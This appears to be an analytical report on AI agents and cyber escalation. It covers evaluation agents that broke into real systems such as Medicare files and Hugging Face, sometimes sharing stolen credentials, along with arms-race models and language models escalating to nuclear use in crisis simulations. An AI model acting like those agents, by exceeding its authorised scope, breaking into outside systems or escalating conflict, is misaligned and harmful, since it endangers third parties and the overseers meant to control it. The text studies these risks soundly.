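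In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, quotes one agent's reasoning that it should carry on with the attack because of "peers doing it". Anderson warns against making too much of this. An agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the others may only have given it an excuse. The board did give agents stolen credentials and working methods that many would not have found alone. Copying therefore helps to explain why the attack on Hugging Face grew so large, but probably not why the agents began to cheat. Agents do not seem to have encouraged one another in Anthropic's cases or in the Medicare break-in, as Albanese described it.

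OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI also ran their hacking tests without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, because they wanted to measure the most the models could do. Anthropic's models still had their safety training. After the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software around its ordinary ChatGPT product could make its models more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems during ExploitGym. The hacking tests therefore probably exaggerate the danger from released products. They are a better guide to what AI companies' internal models may do, and the agent that reached the Medicare files was an internal model.

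### Which break-ins were emergent

The Medicare and gym break-ins were emergent in the sense that a single model showed a tendency nobody had designed, as Claude did when it attempted blackmail. They would not count as emergent under the stricter definition used by Darius and his co-authors, which requires interaction between agents, because each break-in needed only one agent.

The behaviour in Anthropic's cases was only partly emergent. For most of each run, the models were following orders to attack but had misidentified the target. However, nobody designed Opus 4.7 to continue after it had recognised a real company, or Mythos 5 to argue itself out of a correct suspicion. In AISI's tests, one agent carried out most of the deception, though later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

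The Hugging Face attack is the best example of a group property. One agent found 14 sets of user credentials and posted them on the message board, and others built on what it had found. Some individual agents were capable of breaking in, but the organisation of the attack was a property of the group. The stricter definition requires that nobody could have predicted this from the agents individually, which is less clear. OpenAI discovered afterwards that agents had occasionally learned during training to contact one another through improvised channels, so someone who had looked for this habit might have foreseen the result.

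Unlike the flash crash, none of these cases arose from interactions between systems with many different owners. Testing one agent at a time could have caught the behaviour behind the Medicare break-in, but probably not the behaviour behind the attack on Hugging Face.

### If the agent had been Russian or Chinese

In the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent*, Cory Alpert, a researcher at the University of Melbourne, imagines that the agent in the Medicare case had belonged to a Russian or Chinese company. Australia, Alpert writes, would "rightfully assume" that an adversary had made a deliberate political choice. Yet the agent could have had the same task, used the same methods and read the same files.

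The difference would come from what Australian officials believed beforehand. Suppose they put the chance that Beijing ordered a break-in by a Chinese company's agent at 50 per cent, and the chance that Washington ordered one by an American company's agent at 1 per cent. In each case they then learn that the agent took only dull statistics, which they consider four times as likely from a stray agent as from a spy. The chance that Beijing was behind the break-in falls to 20 per cent, and the chance that Washington was falls to about 0.25 per cent. A government could disregard the possibility that Washington was responsible, but would find it hard to do the same for Beijing.

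Such suspicion would have some basis. Chinese law requires companies to assist the country's intelligence services, and a spy agency caught breaking in would give the same explanation as an honest company, that its agent had acted without orders. This is Fearon's problem of private information, since the company knows what it asked the agent to do but has no easy way to prove it. OpenAI could apologise, send an executive before an Australian parliamentary committee and expect people to believe most of what he said. A Chinese company could also offer its records, but Australian investigators would wonder whether it had altered them.

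Still, "rightfully" is too strong. If training that rewards success makes agents break in, Chinese companies that train agents in a similar way should have the same problem. If the Australian government assumed that Beijing had ordered every intrusion by a Chinese agent, it would be ignoring what it learned from the 2026 events involving OpenAI. It could also mistake espionage for a break-in that nobody ordered, because spies can now claim that an agent acted on its own.

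Alpert worries more about a military crisis, when leaders may have only minutes to decide whether an intrusion was an attack. Australia could investigate the Medicare break-in for weeks. His example of a near miss involved false intelligence rather than a break-in. In September, he writes, American forces were preparing to intercept a ship because of an intelligence assessment that it was carrying parts of a Chinese nuclear weapon. Officials then discovered that a chatbot had made up the information. Intercepting the ship would not necessarily have led to fighting, but the case shows that people sometimes find such errors only just in time.

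Australia had time in the Medicare case partly because it had not noticed the break-in. By the time it learned of it, it also knew whose agent was responsible. If Services Australia had found strange files on its server in June, it would not have known who was responsible, much as Hugging Face did not know when it called the FBI. Officials would have had to guess, and during a dispute with China they might well have guessed wrong.

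## Escalation between automated attackers and defenders

In the 2026 break-ins, AI agents did the hacking but people decided how to respond, sometimes months later. If the victims had used AI agents with permission to retaliate, the first response could have come within seconds. In a SIPRI essay, Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva imagine both sides using such agents and warn of a spiral of cyberattacks with real-world consequences unless people supervise the agents and follow procedures for managing escalation.

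They offer this as a hypothetical. For it to happen, five things would have to be true:

1. Both states let their agents choose how to attack or defend, and the agents adapt to what works.
2. Bolder attacks work better than cautious ones.
3. Active defence, which acts inside the attacker's or a third party's network and not only in one's own, works better than ordinary defence.
4. Each side answers the other strongly enough for the exchange to grow.
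5. The exchange does serious harm before anyone stops it.

Attackers already give their agents much of this freedom. The agents that broke into Taiwanese government systems changed their methods between waves, apparently without direction. In April, before that attack and the discovery of exploit_agent, Rickli and Knappe (2026) judged in *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI* that most available agents were semi-autonomous and still needed occasional human help.

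Whether boldness works depends on the attacker's goal. A spy who wants to read a ministry's email for years does better by staying hidden, and Google found that fast automated tools leave obvious traces. An attacker who wants to cause a blackout tomorrow has less reason to hide. An agent rewarded for every computer it enters would probably learn to act boldly, but one penalized whenever a defender notices it would learn stealth. The state that trains the agent therefore has some control over how boldly it acts.

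### Active defence in use

Most automated defence stays inside the network it protects. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that connect suspicious signals, search for more evidence and begin to contain an intrusion almost immediately. Cutting off an infected computer does not affect the attacker's own systems, so it gives the attacker little reason to retaliate.

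Police forces have used automation to remove malware from other people's computers. In 2019 the French gendarmerie took over a server that controlled a worm called Retadup and used it to send a command that disabled the worm on more than 850,000 computers, many of them in Latin America. In January 2025 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted PlugX, a spying program that it said the Chinese government had paid hackers to develop, from about 4,200 American computers. In both operations people chose the target and the command, and software repeated the command thousands of times. Neither operation damaged the attackers' own computers, and there is no public sign that either provoked a counterattack.

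A well-meant automated response can harm people who had no part in the original attack. In August 2003 someone released Welchia, a worm that broke into computers to remove another worm and install Microsoft's fix. Its spread clogged networks, and in September it disrupted the US State Department's system for checking visa applicants.

Much less is known about automated systems that strike back at an attacker's computers. Snowden's account of MonsterMind remains unconfirmed. Japan passed a law in May 2025 that lets its police and armed forces disable servers used in attacks, but they normally need approval from an independent body first. *Passive Hack-Back Strategies for Cyber Attribution* (2025) still treats direct fights between hostile and defensive AI agents as a future possibility and concentrates on milder methods, such as decoys that help a defender track the attacker.

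### Attacking agents against defending agents

Recent tests suggest that AI agents can defend a network well without leaving it. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent attack simulated networks, first undefended and then defended by AI agents. On networks of 6 and 30 computers, the attacker captured every target when there was no defence, but none against the best defence. In an exercise modelled on military intelligence, it took over all 16 computers when they were undefended and none when they were defended. In a simulated company, the defence slowed the attacker to a third of its speed and reduced the number of computers it took over by 45 per cent.

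The defending agents fixed weaknesses, watched for intruders and responded to them inside the network. A smaller model also defended some networks well, but in the simulated company it locked itself out and failed to replace stolen passwords. The attacker took over 11 of 13 computers, as many as with no defence, even though the smaller model had noticed the intrusion ten times as fast as the larger one. Several researchers work for Alias Robotics, which sells AI security software and so has an interest in good results.

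In an earlier series of contests, described in *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), teams of AI agents running on the same Claude model attacked each other's systems while defending their own. Of 23 matches, 12 were draws, and most often neither team captured anything. According to *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), the agents repaired 54.3 per cent of the flaws they had to defend but gained initial access in 28.3 per cent of their attacks. The difference was no longer statistically significant when a successful defence also had to keep services running and stop every intrusion. *Certifying Ghosts* calls this "an equilibrium, not an attacker runaway", though 23 matches are too few to show that attack and defence were evenly matched.

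If ordinary defence works this well, a defending agent has less reason to learn to strike back. But neither study measured whether attacking the intruder's own computers would have worked better, or followed the same agents over many rounds of learning. The claim that active defence works better is therefore largely untested.

### Richardson's arms-race equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began to describe the causes of war in equations while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. His model of an arms race, as given by Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, has one equation for each country:

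d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

Here *x* and *y* are the two countries' levels of arms, and the left-hand sides are how fast those levels change. For a cyber conflict, *x* and *y* can stand for the intensity of each side's attacks. The coefficients *k* and *l* measure how strongly each side reacts to the other, while *a* and *b* measure fatigue, the cost and exhaustion that make a side cut back more when its own level is already high. The constants *g* and *h* are grievances, such as old quarrels, which keep a side armed even if its rival disarms.

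In Richardson's model of an arms race between two countries, *a* and *b* measure each country's self-restraint, and *k* and *l* measure how strongly each fears the other. The race is stable if *ab* > *kl*, which *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (Faria and Martynyuk, 2026) interprets as self-restraint outweighing mutual fear. Both countries' arms levels then settle. If *kl* is larger, they grow faster and faster. Because only the products matter, strong restraint in one country can offset strong fear in the other.

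The evidence that real arms races follow these equations is weak. Richardson found support in the military spending of the two European alliances between 1908 and 1914, but he noted that other wars had no arms race before them. Smith reports that most surveys of later research found limited evidence of stable equations of this kind. The model fitted India and Pakistan better from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both became nuclear powers. Military spending can also grow exponentially for domestic reasons. Richardson's model contains no decision to go to war, so an unstable race could end in bankruptcy rather than war.

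Richardson said his arms race equations described what people would do "if they did not stop to think". Software that follows a fixed retaliation rule fits that description better than a government does. Agents built on language models fit it less well because they can reconsider, as some of Anthropic's agents did when they undid their sabotage and agreed to a truce.

### Answering in proportion to the last attack

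In a simpler version of Richardson's model, two sides take turns. State A's agent attacks first. If State B's agent responds with 1.5 times the intensity it received, and A's agent responds with 0.8 times the intensity it received, each full exchange multiplies the intensity by 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. After ten exchanges, A's attacks are about six times as intense as its first. If A's factor is 0.6 instead, each exchange multiplies the intensity by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, and the conflict dies down.

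| Full exchanges | A's attacks with factors 1.5 and 0.8 | A's attacks with factors 1.5 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 38 | 0.12 |

This is Richardson's stability condition in another form. In his equations without grievances, A's level settles at *k*/*a* times B's, and B's at *l*/*b* times A's, when the other side's level stays fixed. These ratios are the response factors, and their product is below 1 exactly when *ab* > *kl*.

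In the growing exchange, A always does less to B than B just did to it, so A's officials could honestly say that they were showing restraint. But to make the exchange shrink, A would have to keep its factor below 1 / 1.5, or about 0.67. A shrinking exchange can still do a lot of damage. With factors of 1.5 for B and 0.6 for A, A's attacks eventually add up to 10 times the intensity of its first attack, and B's add up to 15 times that intensity.

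Old grievances can keep even a stable exchange going. Suppose each side adds 1 unit to every response because of a separate quarrel. With factors of 1.5 and 0.6, the attacks then settle at 16 for A and 25 for B. Two rivals could therefore hack each other heavily for years without the attacks continuing to grow.

Nobody has measured the response factors of states' cyber agents. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) reports that language models in repeated games generally play tit-for-tat, which means they seldom start a conflict but respond in kind. Two such agents would each have a factor of 1, so their exchange would neither grow nor shrink. But if each overestimates the harm it suffered by 10 per cent, the product of their factors becomes 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21, and the exchange grows slightly faster than in the first example. Such errors are likely, since companies and governments often need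 months to work out how much harm a cyberattack did.

People also escalate when they are only trying to match each other. In a 2003 experiment by Sukhwinder Shergill and colleagues, pairs of volunteers took turns pressing on each other's fingers and were told to match the force they had just felt. The force rose by an average of 38 per cent at every turn, because people feel the force they apply less strongly than the force someone else applies to them.

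Other experiments have found escalation between AI models. Lazer and colleagues built a prototype in which an attacking and a defending model exchanged moves in text, and both escalated in the second round. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models played national leaders who could negotiate, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. All five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, although they chose peaceful actions more often than escalatory ones. Those five models are now several generations old, and neither experiment involved real networks. Rickli and Knappe cite research in which different models played a prisoner's dilemma differently, so a state's response factor could depend partly on which model it uses.

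Governments have so far usually responded to cyber operations mildly, late or not at all, which suggests factors well below 1. Agents could have higher factors, especially if their training rewards them only for stopping attacks. The factors could also change over time, for example if officials become more cautious as the damage grows or an agent runs out of reachable targets.

### Speed and delay

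If the response factors are 1.5 and 0.8, it takes 26 exchanges for the attacks to become more than 100 times as intense. Officials have nearly four weeks to notice and intervene if there is one exchange a day, but less than half a minute if there is one a second. With factors of 1.5 and 0.6, the conflict would die down, and faster agents would make it die down sooner.

The same holds in Richardson's equations. If both sides do everything 1,000 times as fast, all four coefficients are multiplied by 1,000. The products *ab* and *kl* both become a million times as large, so whichever was larger remains larger.

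That reasoning assumes that information speeds up as much as the reactions do. Faria and Martynyuk studied what happens when both sides act on information that is out of date, and found that even a race with *ab* > *kl* becomes unstable if the delay exceeds

*π*[(*a* + *b*) − √((*a* + *b*)² − 4*D*)] / (4*D*), where *D* = *ab* − *kl*.

For the stable exchange from before, with *k* = 1.5, *l* = 0.6, *a* = *b* = 1 and time in hours, the formula gives a limit of 0.81 hours, or about 48 minutes. If the information is older than that, each side keeps overshooting, and the swings get larger. If both sides' agents react ten times as fast, the limit falls to about five minutes. Fast agents are therefore more dangerous when they rely on slow intelligence. An agent can counterattack in a second, but finding out who was behind an intrusion may take weeks.

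Delay in the model only makes information older and does not change the response factors, so this result is not an argument against letting people review an agent's decisions. In practice, officials who use an hour to find out that an intrusion did little harm can choose a smaller response, which lowers their side's factor.

Agents might also react to attacks that have not happened. *The Politics of Speed* (2026), Tshilidzi Marwala's article for the United Nations University, describes a state whose AI estimates a 70 per cent chance of an enemy attack and prepares its defences. The enemy's AI classifies these preparations as a sign of an imminent attack and prepares too, which seems to confirm the first forecast. Marwala fears that such loops could cause "flash wars" and proposes deliberately slowing some decisions so that people can check them.

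### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Marwala's phrase recalls the stock market's flash crash, the best-documented case of automated programs driving one another to extremes. Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, published their findings on the crash in September 2010 (listed on the CFTC page *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*). *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2014) quotes those findings at length and analyses the trading records.

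At 2:32 p.m., on a day when prices were already unstable, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The contracts followed the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, first bought many of the contracts and then resold them, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster, even though fewer and fewer buyers wanted to keep the contracts. In 13 minutes the price fell by 5.1 per cent, and offers to buy shrank to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning.

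At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completed no trades. The programs therefore had no new trades to react to, and buyers had time to return. Prices steadied when trading resumed, then rose by 6.4 per cent over the next 23 minutes.

In a later version of the study, Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders reacted to prices during the crash much as they had on the three previous days. The researchers concluded that high-frequency trading had worsened the crash but not caused it.

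The five-second pause applied to only one market, and many shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those at 2:40. In June the SEC approved a pause across all American stock markets. Trading in a stock would stop for five minutes if its price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010).

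No one could impose such a pause on two states. The futures contracts all traded on a single exchange, whose rules every trader had accepted. Cyberattacks pass through networks owned by many companies in many countries, and no regulator has authority over both governments. Rickli and Knappe note that international forums on cyber security and autonomous weapons have struggled to reach agreement. Even a voluntary pause would face a commitment problem, because either side could use the time to get further into the other's networks. Stock exchanges also cancelled the most extreme trades afterwards, but the harm from a blackout cannot be reversed that way.

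Each government can still pause its own agents. If A stops retaliating, its response factor falls to zero, and an exchange that consists only of retaliation ends after B's next move. Pausing would not end the exchange if B had other reasons to attack. Boulanin and his co-authors mention that AI laboratories already use monitoring systems with "circuit breakers" that call in a person when an agent crosses a threshold. A state could set the threshold at any action outside its own networks, so that its agents could defend at full speed but would need approval to strike back.

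### No documented exchange between states

As of early December 2026, no government or security company appears to have publicly documented two states' automated systems attacking each other in turn at machine speed. The best-known case of suspected retaliation, the attacks on American banks after Stuxnet, was planned by people and began about two years after researchers discovered the worm.

Criminals have used malware to remove their rivals' malware. In early 2004, the makers of the Netsky and Bagle worms spent weeks releasing new versions, and Netsky deleted Bagle from the computers it infected. People wrote each new version, which limited how quickly either side could respond.

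Short exchanges between states' automated attackers and defenders might have happened in secret. One that ended within seconds could have left traces only in classified logs. An exchange that kept growing would be much harder to hide, because it would eventually cause failures that outsiders noticed. The lack of public cases is therefore better evidence against large escalations than against small ones. It is weak evidence about the future, because no state has been confirmed to let its defensive software strike back at an attacker without human approval.

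## Whether cyber operations lead to wider conflict

States have seldom responded to cyber operations with force, and so far people have made those decisions. If governments held back because of features of cyber operations that AI is now changing, their past restraint will not reliably predict how they respond in the future.

### The record since 2000

In *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict between Rival Antagonists* (2014), Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness counted 110 publicly known cyber incidents between rival states from 2001 to 2011. They studied 126 pairs of rivals, such as India and Pakistan, and found that only 20 pairs had used cyber operations against each other. Most of the incidents were minor.

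*The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (2019), by Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen, examines a longer record of 272 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. The target responded with its own cyber operation within a year in only about a third of cases, and most of those responses were mild, such as defacing a website.

These counts miss operations that stayed secret, though an armed reprisal would be hard to hide. A bigger problem is that governments choose operations they expect to get away with. A state that expects missile strikes in retaliation for a blackout doesn't cause the blackout, so the data cannot show how a victim would respond to one.

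The sample is also small for estimating the rate of a rare event. If none of the 272 operations led to armed force, the true rate could still be as high as 3 / 272, or about 1.1 per cent, by the statistical "rule of three". If AI raised the number of such operations to 1,000 a year, even a rate of 0.1 per cent would produce an average of one armed reprisal a year.

In *Invisible Digital Front* (2019), Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov found that cyber attacks had little or no effect on the fighting in Ukraine, although one might expect an effect during a war, when states have already given up most of their restraint. They compared the timing of 1,841 cyber attacks and 26,289 military operations between 2014 and 2016. Violence by one side tended to bring violence by the other, but hackers on both sides had trouble responding to events on the battlefield. Data from Syria's civil war gave a similar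 result. The Ukrainian data end before NotPetya, the most damaging cyber attack on the country.

Experiments can test how people would respond to attacks that have not happened. For *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans how their country should respond to attacks that differed only in means and did the same damage. People were much less willing to retaliate with force against a cyberattack than against a conventional or nuclear attack. In war games that Schneider had observed at the US Naval War College between 2011 and 2016, players also rarely answered cyberattacks with force.

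That caution may disappear when a cyberattack kills people. In *Cyberterrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (2022), Ryan Shandler and colleagues showed fictional television reports of attacks on infrastructure to 2,028 people in the United States, Britain and Israel. Cyberattacks produced strong support for military retaliation only when they killed people, and anger explained this better than fear did. The attackers in those reports were terrorists, and people might be more careful about retaliating against a nuclear-armed state.

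### Cases in which force and cyber operations met

On 5 May 2019 Israeli aircraft bombed a building in Gaza that Israel said housed Hamas's cyber unit. Many commentators called it the first immediate armed response to a cyberattack. But the Israeli military said it had stopped the cyberattack before it bombed the building. Israel and Palestinian groups were also in the middle of their heaviest fighting in years, with hundreds of rockets and air strikes in two days. Israel might well have bombed the building even without the cyberattack.

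An American drone killed Junaid Hussain, a British hacker who worked for Islamic State, in Syria in August 2015. Hussain had published personal details of American soldiers and encouraged people to attack them. The United States was already bombing Islamic State, so the killing did not start a conflict.

Cyber operations have sometimes taken the place of force. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off air strikes at the last moment. American officials told reporters that the United States had gone ahead with a cyber operation against Iranian military computers.

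In April 2020 hackers tried to disrupt Israeli water facilities, and Israeli officials blamed Iran. The next month a cyberattack caused days of traffic jams at Iran's Shahid Rajaee port. The Washington Post reported that Israel was behind it, apparently in retaliation. Neither country responded with missiles, although they later fought openly for other reasons.

Albania gave one of the strongest peacetime responses to a cyberattack. After an attack shut down government websites and services in July 2022, it blamed Iran, broke off diplomatic relations and expelled Iran's diplomats. Albania belongs to NATO, so it could have asked its allies to treat the attack as grounds for collective defence. Its prime minister said he had considered this and decided against it.

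### Why states have held back, and whether AI changes this

*Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023), by Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan, argues that cyber operations are poor tools for escalation because they depend on secrecy, have limited effects that are hard to predict, and often take too long to prepare to be used in a quick reply. Other researchers say escalation is also limited by doubt about who was responsible and by a widespread belief that hacking is less serious than force.

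Most cyber operations do damage that people can repair, which gives leaders little reason to risk a war. Even NotPetya led only to sanctions and criminal charges. AI could let an attacker hit a hundred hospitals at once instead of one, and the experiment by Shandler and colleagues suggests that the public would respond differently if people died. But damaging a power plant still requires detailed knowledge of its equipment, such as Stuxnet's makers had of the equipment at Natanz. The best-documented operations run by AI mainly stole or searched for information, with no public sign that they broke any machinery.

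AI can also connect hacking more closely with armed attacks. An intrusion that helps someone aim a missile is more dangerous than its direct damage suggests. In September 2026, Anthropic disrupted an actor linked to Iran that had used Claude to help build software for tracking American warships from public information. Schuler (2026) notes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the actor also had Claude research flaws in ships' communications equipment.

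Secrecy lets both sides avoid a public confrontation. In *Secret Wars* (2018), Austin Carson argues that governments often keep quiet about a rival's covert actions because publicity would create pressure to respond. Maness and Valeriano's *The Impact of Cyber Conflict on International Interactions* (2016) offers some support for this. Attacks that flood a website with traffic do little lasting harm but are among the most visible, and they had the clearest effect on relations between rivals.

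AI probably makes cyber operations harder to keep secret. Fast automated tools leave more traces, and AI companies can see what attackers ask their models to do. Anthropic, Google and Dream have all published accounts of attacks by AI agents. A government that would once have complained in private may now have to explain to voters why it did nothing. But the public may pay less attention to each attack if there are thousands.

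AI has weakened the restraint imposed by slow preparation more than any other. A state that wants to retaliate through a rival's networks needs a way in. Finding one once took hackers months or years, but the AI agents that attacked Taiwan's government needed only days.

If AI makes cyber operations faster to prepare, a leader in a crisis will more often have one ready. That should make cyber retaliation more common, but it could make armed retaliation less common if leaders use cyber operations instead of air strikes, as Trump did against Iran in 2019. Faster preparation helps less against military networks that are not connected to the internet, and an attacker still cannot be sure how much damage an operation will do.

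### Doubt about who attacked

Governments hesitate to punish a state that may be innocent, and many attackers have only loose ties to a government. *From Protest to Power Plant* (Derbyshire, Selck-Paulsson et al., 2025) studies groups that present themselves as activists but attack industrial equipment. In 2023 the group CyberAv3ngers attacked controllers made by the Israeli company Unitronics and left 180 customers of an Irish water supplier without water for two days. American agencies linked the group to Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

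Derbyshire and colleagues propose judging such groups by the harm they do, how closely their aims match their government's, and how involved that government is. Government involvement is usually the hardest to establish, because a group can attack exactly the targets its government would choose without being ordered to.

The victim of a cyber operation may be able to say little about its attacker, as a recent break-in at American intelligence agencies shows. On 24 November 2026 The New York Times reported that hackers had entered a system that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence use to analyse public and commercial data. The Associated Press confirmed the break-in through a source (Backus and Miller, 2026, *CIA hacked in cybersecurity breech*), and Starks (2026) confirmed it separately in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*. The sources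 said the hackers had not reached classified information, and it was unclear who the hackers were.

ThreatRoundup's *Hackers Hit the CIA's Unclassified Open-Source Intel System* (2026) relays reports that the hackers used ARTEX, a Chinese-made platform that connects a language model to automated hacking tools. The two agencies had not confirmed this. Even if it is true, the tool's origin does not show that the hackers were Chinese. The break-in would be unlikely to cause a war in any case, since foreign intelligence services are expected to spy on the CIA.

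AI increases this doubt about who is responsible for an attack, because it gives small groups skills that only states used to have and because some AI agents break into systems without orders. In calm times, more doubt should mean fewer reprisals. Suppose the victim gains 10 by punishing the right state and loses 40 by punishing the wrong one. Retaliation is then worthwhile only if the victim is more than 80 per cent sure, because at 80 per cent the expected gain (0.8 × 10) equals the expected loss (0.2 × 40).

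That threshold falls if waiting is dangerous. Suppose the victim would lose 30 by not answering a real attack, because the attacker would strike again. At 50 per cent confidence, the expected result of retaliating is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 40 = −15, and the expected result of waiting is 0.5 × −30 = −15. Above 50 per cent, retaliating has the better expected result. A government that comes to fear another attack would therefore retaliate on evidence it previously thought too weak.

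AI seems to have had the least effect on the belief that hacking is less serious than using force. Australia treated the break-in at its Medicare website as a company's failure, and people may find it easier to forgive a machine's mistake than an attack that an officer ordered. But people formed that belief while cyberattacks rarely killed anyone, and a deadly attack might change it.

### Cyber operations in a crisis

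In *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), Jason Healey and Robert Jervis accept that cyber operations have mostly been stabilising. They argue that in calm times these operations relieve pressure by giving leaders an option short of force. But they expect this to change in a crisis, when war seems close and the same operations could help to start it.

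One reason cyber operations could lead to wider conflict is that a cyber weapon can become useless as soon as the target fixes the flaw it depends on. A state that expects war has an incentive to use the weapon before that happens, which is a version of the first-strike advantage in Fearon's model. Another reason is that spying and preparing an attack look alike. An intruder in a network that warns of missile launches may only be reading messages, but the victim has to consider that the intruder may be about to disable the warnings.

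The data on rivals do not refute this argument, because most of the recorded incidents happened when neither side expected war, and cyber operations could be safe at those times but dangerous in a crisis. But Healey and Jervis have little direct evidence for their argument, and nobody has shown that a cyber operation turned a crisis between two states into a war. Lonergan and Lonergan also point out that a leader who chooses a cyber operation may be signalling that they want to avoid force.

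Healey and Jervis's argument becomes more worrying if AI makes flaws easier to find and defenders fix them within days. Each side's cyber weapons will then stop working sooner, making it more tempting to use them early. But each side can also find replacements more quickly, which reduces that temptation. Which effect is larger probably depends on how well protected the target is.

A crisis also makes ordinary failures more dangerous. In the same month as the CIA break-in, a highly classified communications network at the National Security Agency went down. Officials said a cyberattack had not caused the outage, according to Xinhua's *Unclassified materials from CIA, intelligence office exposed in cyberattack* (2026). They had time to reach that conclusion, but if the network had failed while Chinese ships were surrounding Taiwan, some officials would have wanted to act before engineers had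 found the cause.

### Language models in simulated crises

AI could also affect a crisis through the advice it gives. Armed forces already use language models to analyse intelligence, and officials may start asking them what an enemy intends or how to respond. Researchers have studied this by having models play the leaders of imaginary countries.

In a 2024 study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had eight copies of an AI model each run a simulated country for 14 simulated days. Each simulation started from a calm situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. The countries often built up their weapons, and in rare cases they used nuclear ones. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet trained to be helpful and safe, and governments would be unlikely to use that version as an adviser.

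Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, as leaders of nuclear-armed states in crisis. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total. Some had a deadline, and others could run for up to 40 turns.

Each turn, each model first assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced an intended action and chose its actual one, without seeing the opponent's choice. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw these actions only as descriptions, so they had to judge which were more extreme.

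Every game included nuclear threats, and the models often went on to use smaller, "tactical" nuclear weapons. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons or escalated further.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
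| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column makes GPT-5.2 look more extreme than it was. The simulation sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to represent an accident, and this caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. The accidents were small escalations, though, because GPT-5.2 had already chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a large nuclear campaign in the other. Only Gemini chose all-out war itself, and it did so once.

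Only the side that had the accident knew it was an accident, while the other side saw a violent act and had to guess whether it was deliberate. A government would be in much the same position as the side that had the accident if its AI agent broke into a foreign network without orders.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Its opponents had come to predict restraint and sometimes failed to anticipate the attack. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the time limit may not explain the whole difference. Still, testing an AI adviser only in calm conditions could miss how it behaves when it is about to lose.

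Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, from a minimal one to surrender, and no model chose any of them during the tournament. When models backed down, they only reduced their level of violence. In Fearon's terms, they could not reach a settlement that required giving something up, even when fighting on would leave them worse off.

### What the simulations can and cannot show

Simulations are limited evidence of how decisions would be made in a real crisis, because nobody dies in them. The models were also trained on many novels and strategy books in which nuclear crises escalate, so they may have been continuing a familiar kind of story. All 21 of Payne's games ended with a winner, so a model aiming to win had reason to keep escalating. Payne also gave one of the two states a risk-taking leader.

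The same objection applies to human players, who also know they are playing a game. Yet people in such games have tended to be more cautious. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), Reid Pauly examined records of American war games from the Cold War and found players very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. The comparison is rough, because those games differed from Payne's in many ways and no people played Payne's version.

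*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, made a fairer comparison by giving the same imagined US-China crisis to language models and 214 national security experts. The models often agreed with the experts on the general course but differed on particular actions. Payne describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was described. Their behaviour also hardly changed when the people involved were described differently, so a model used as an adviser might recommend the same threat against a cautious leader as against a reckless one.

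Models also differ a good deal. In a 2025 benchmark from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, Jensen and colleagues asked seven models to choose between responses to foreign policy problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o recommended escalation less often than several of the others. Yet in Payne's games, a later Claude model used nuclear weapons most often. The two studies used different models and tasks, so neither result shows that a company's models are generally peaceful or warlike.

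The simulations are better evidence of how models can fail than of how often they would. They are a good reason for a government to test an AI adviser in a scenario with a deadline, a losing position and an accident before relying on it. But they don't establish how likely the adviser would be to cause a war, which would also depend on who read its advice and whether they believed it.

### The Chinese ship

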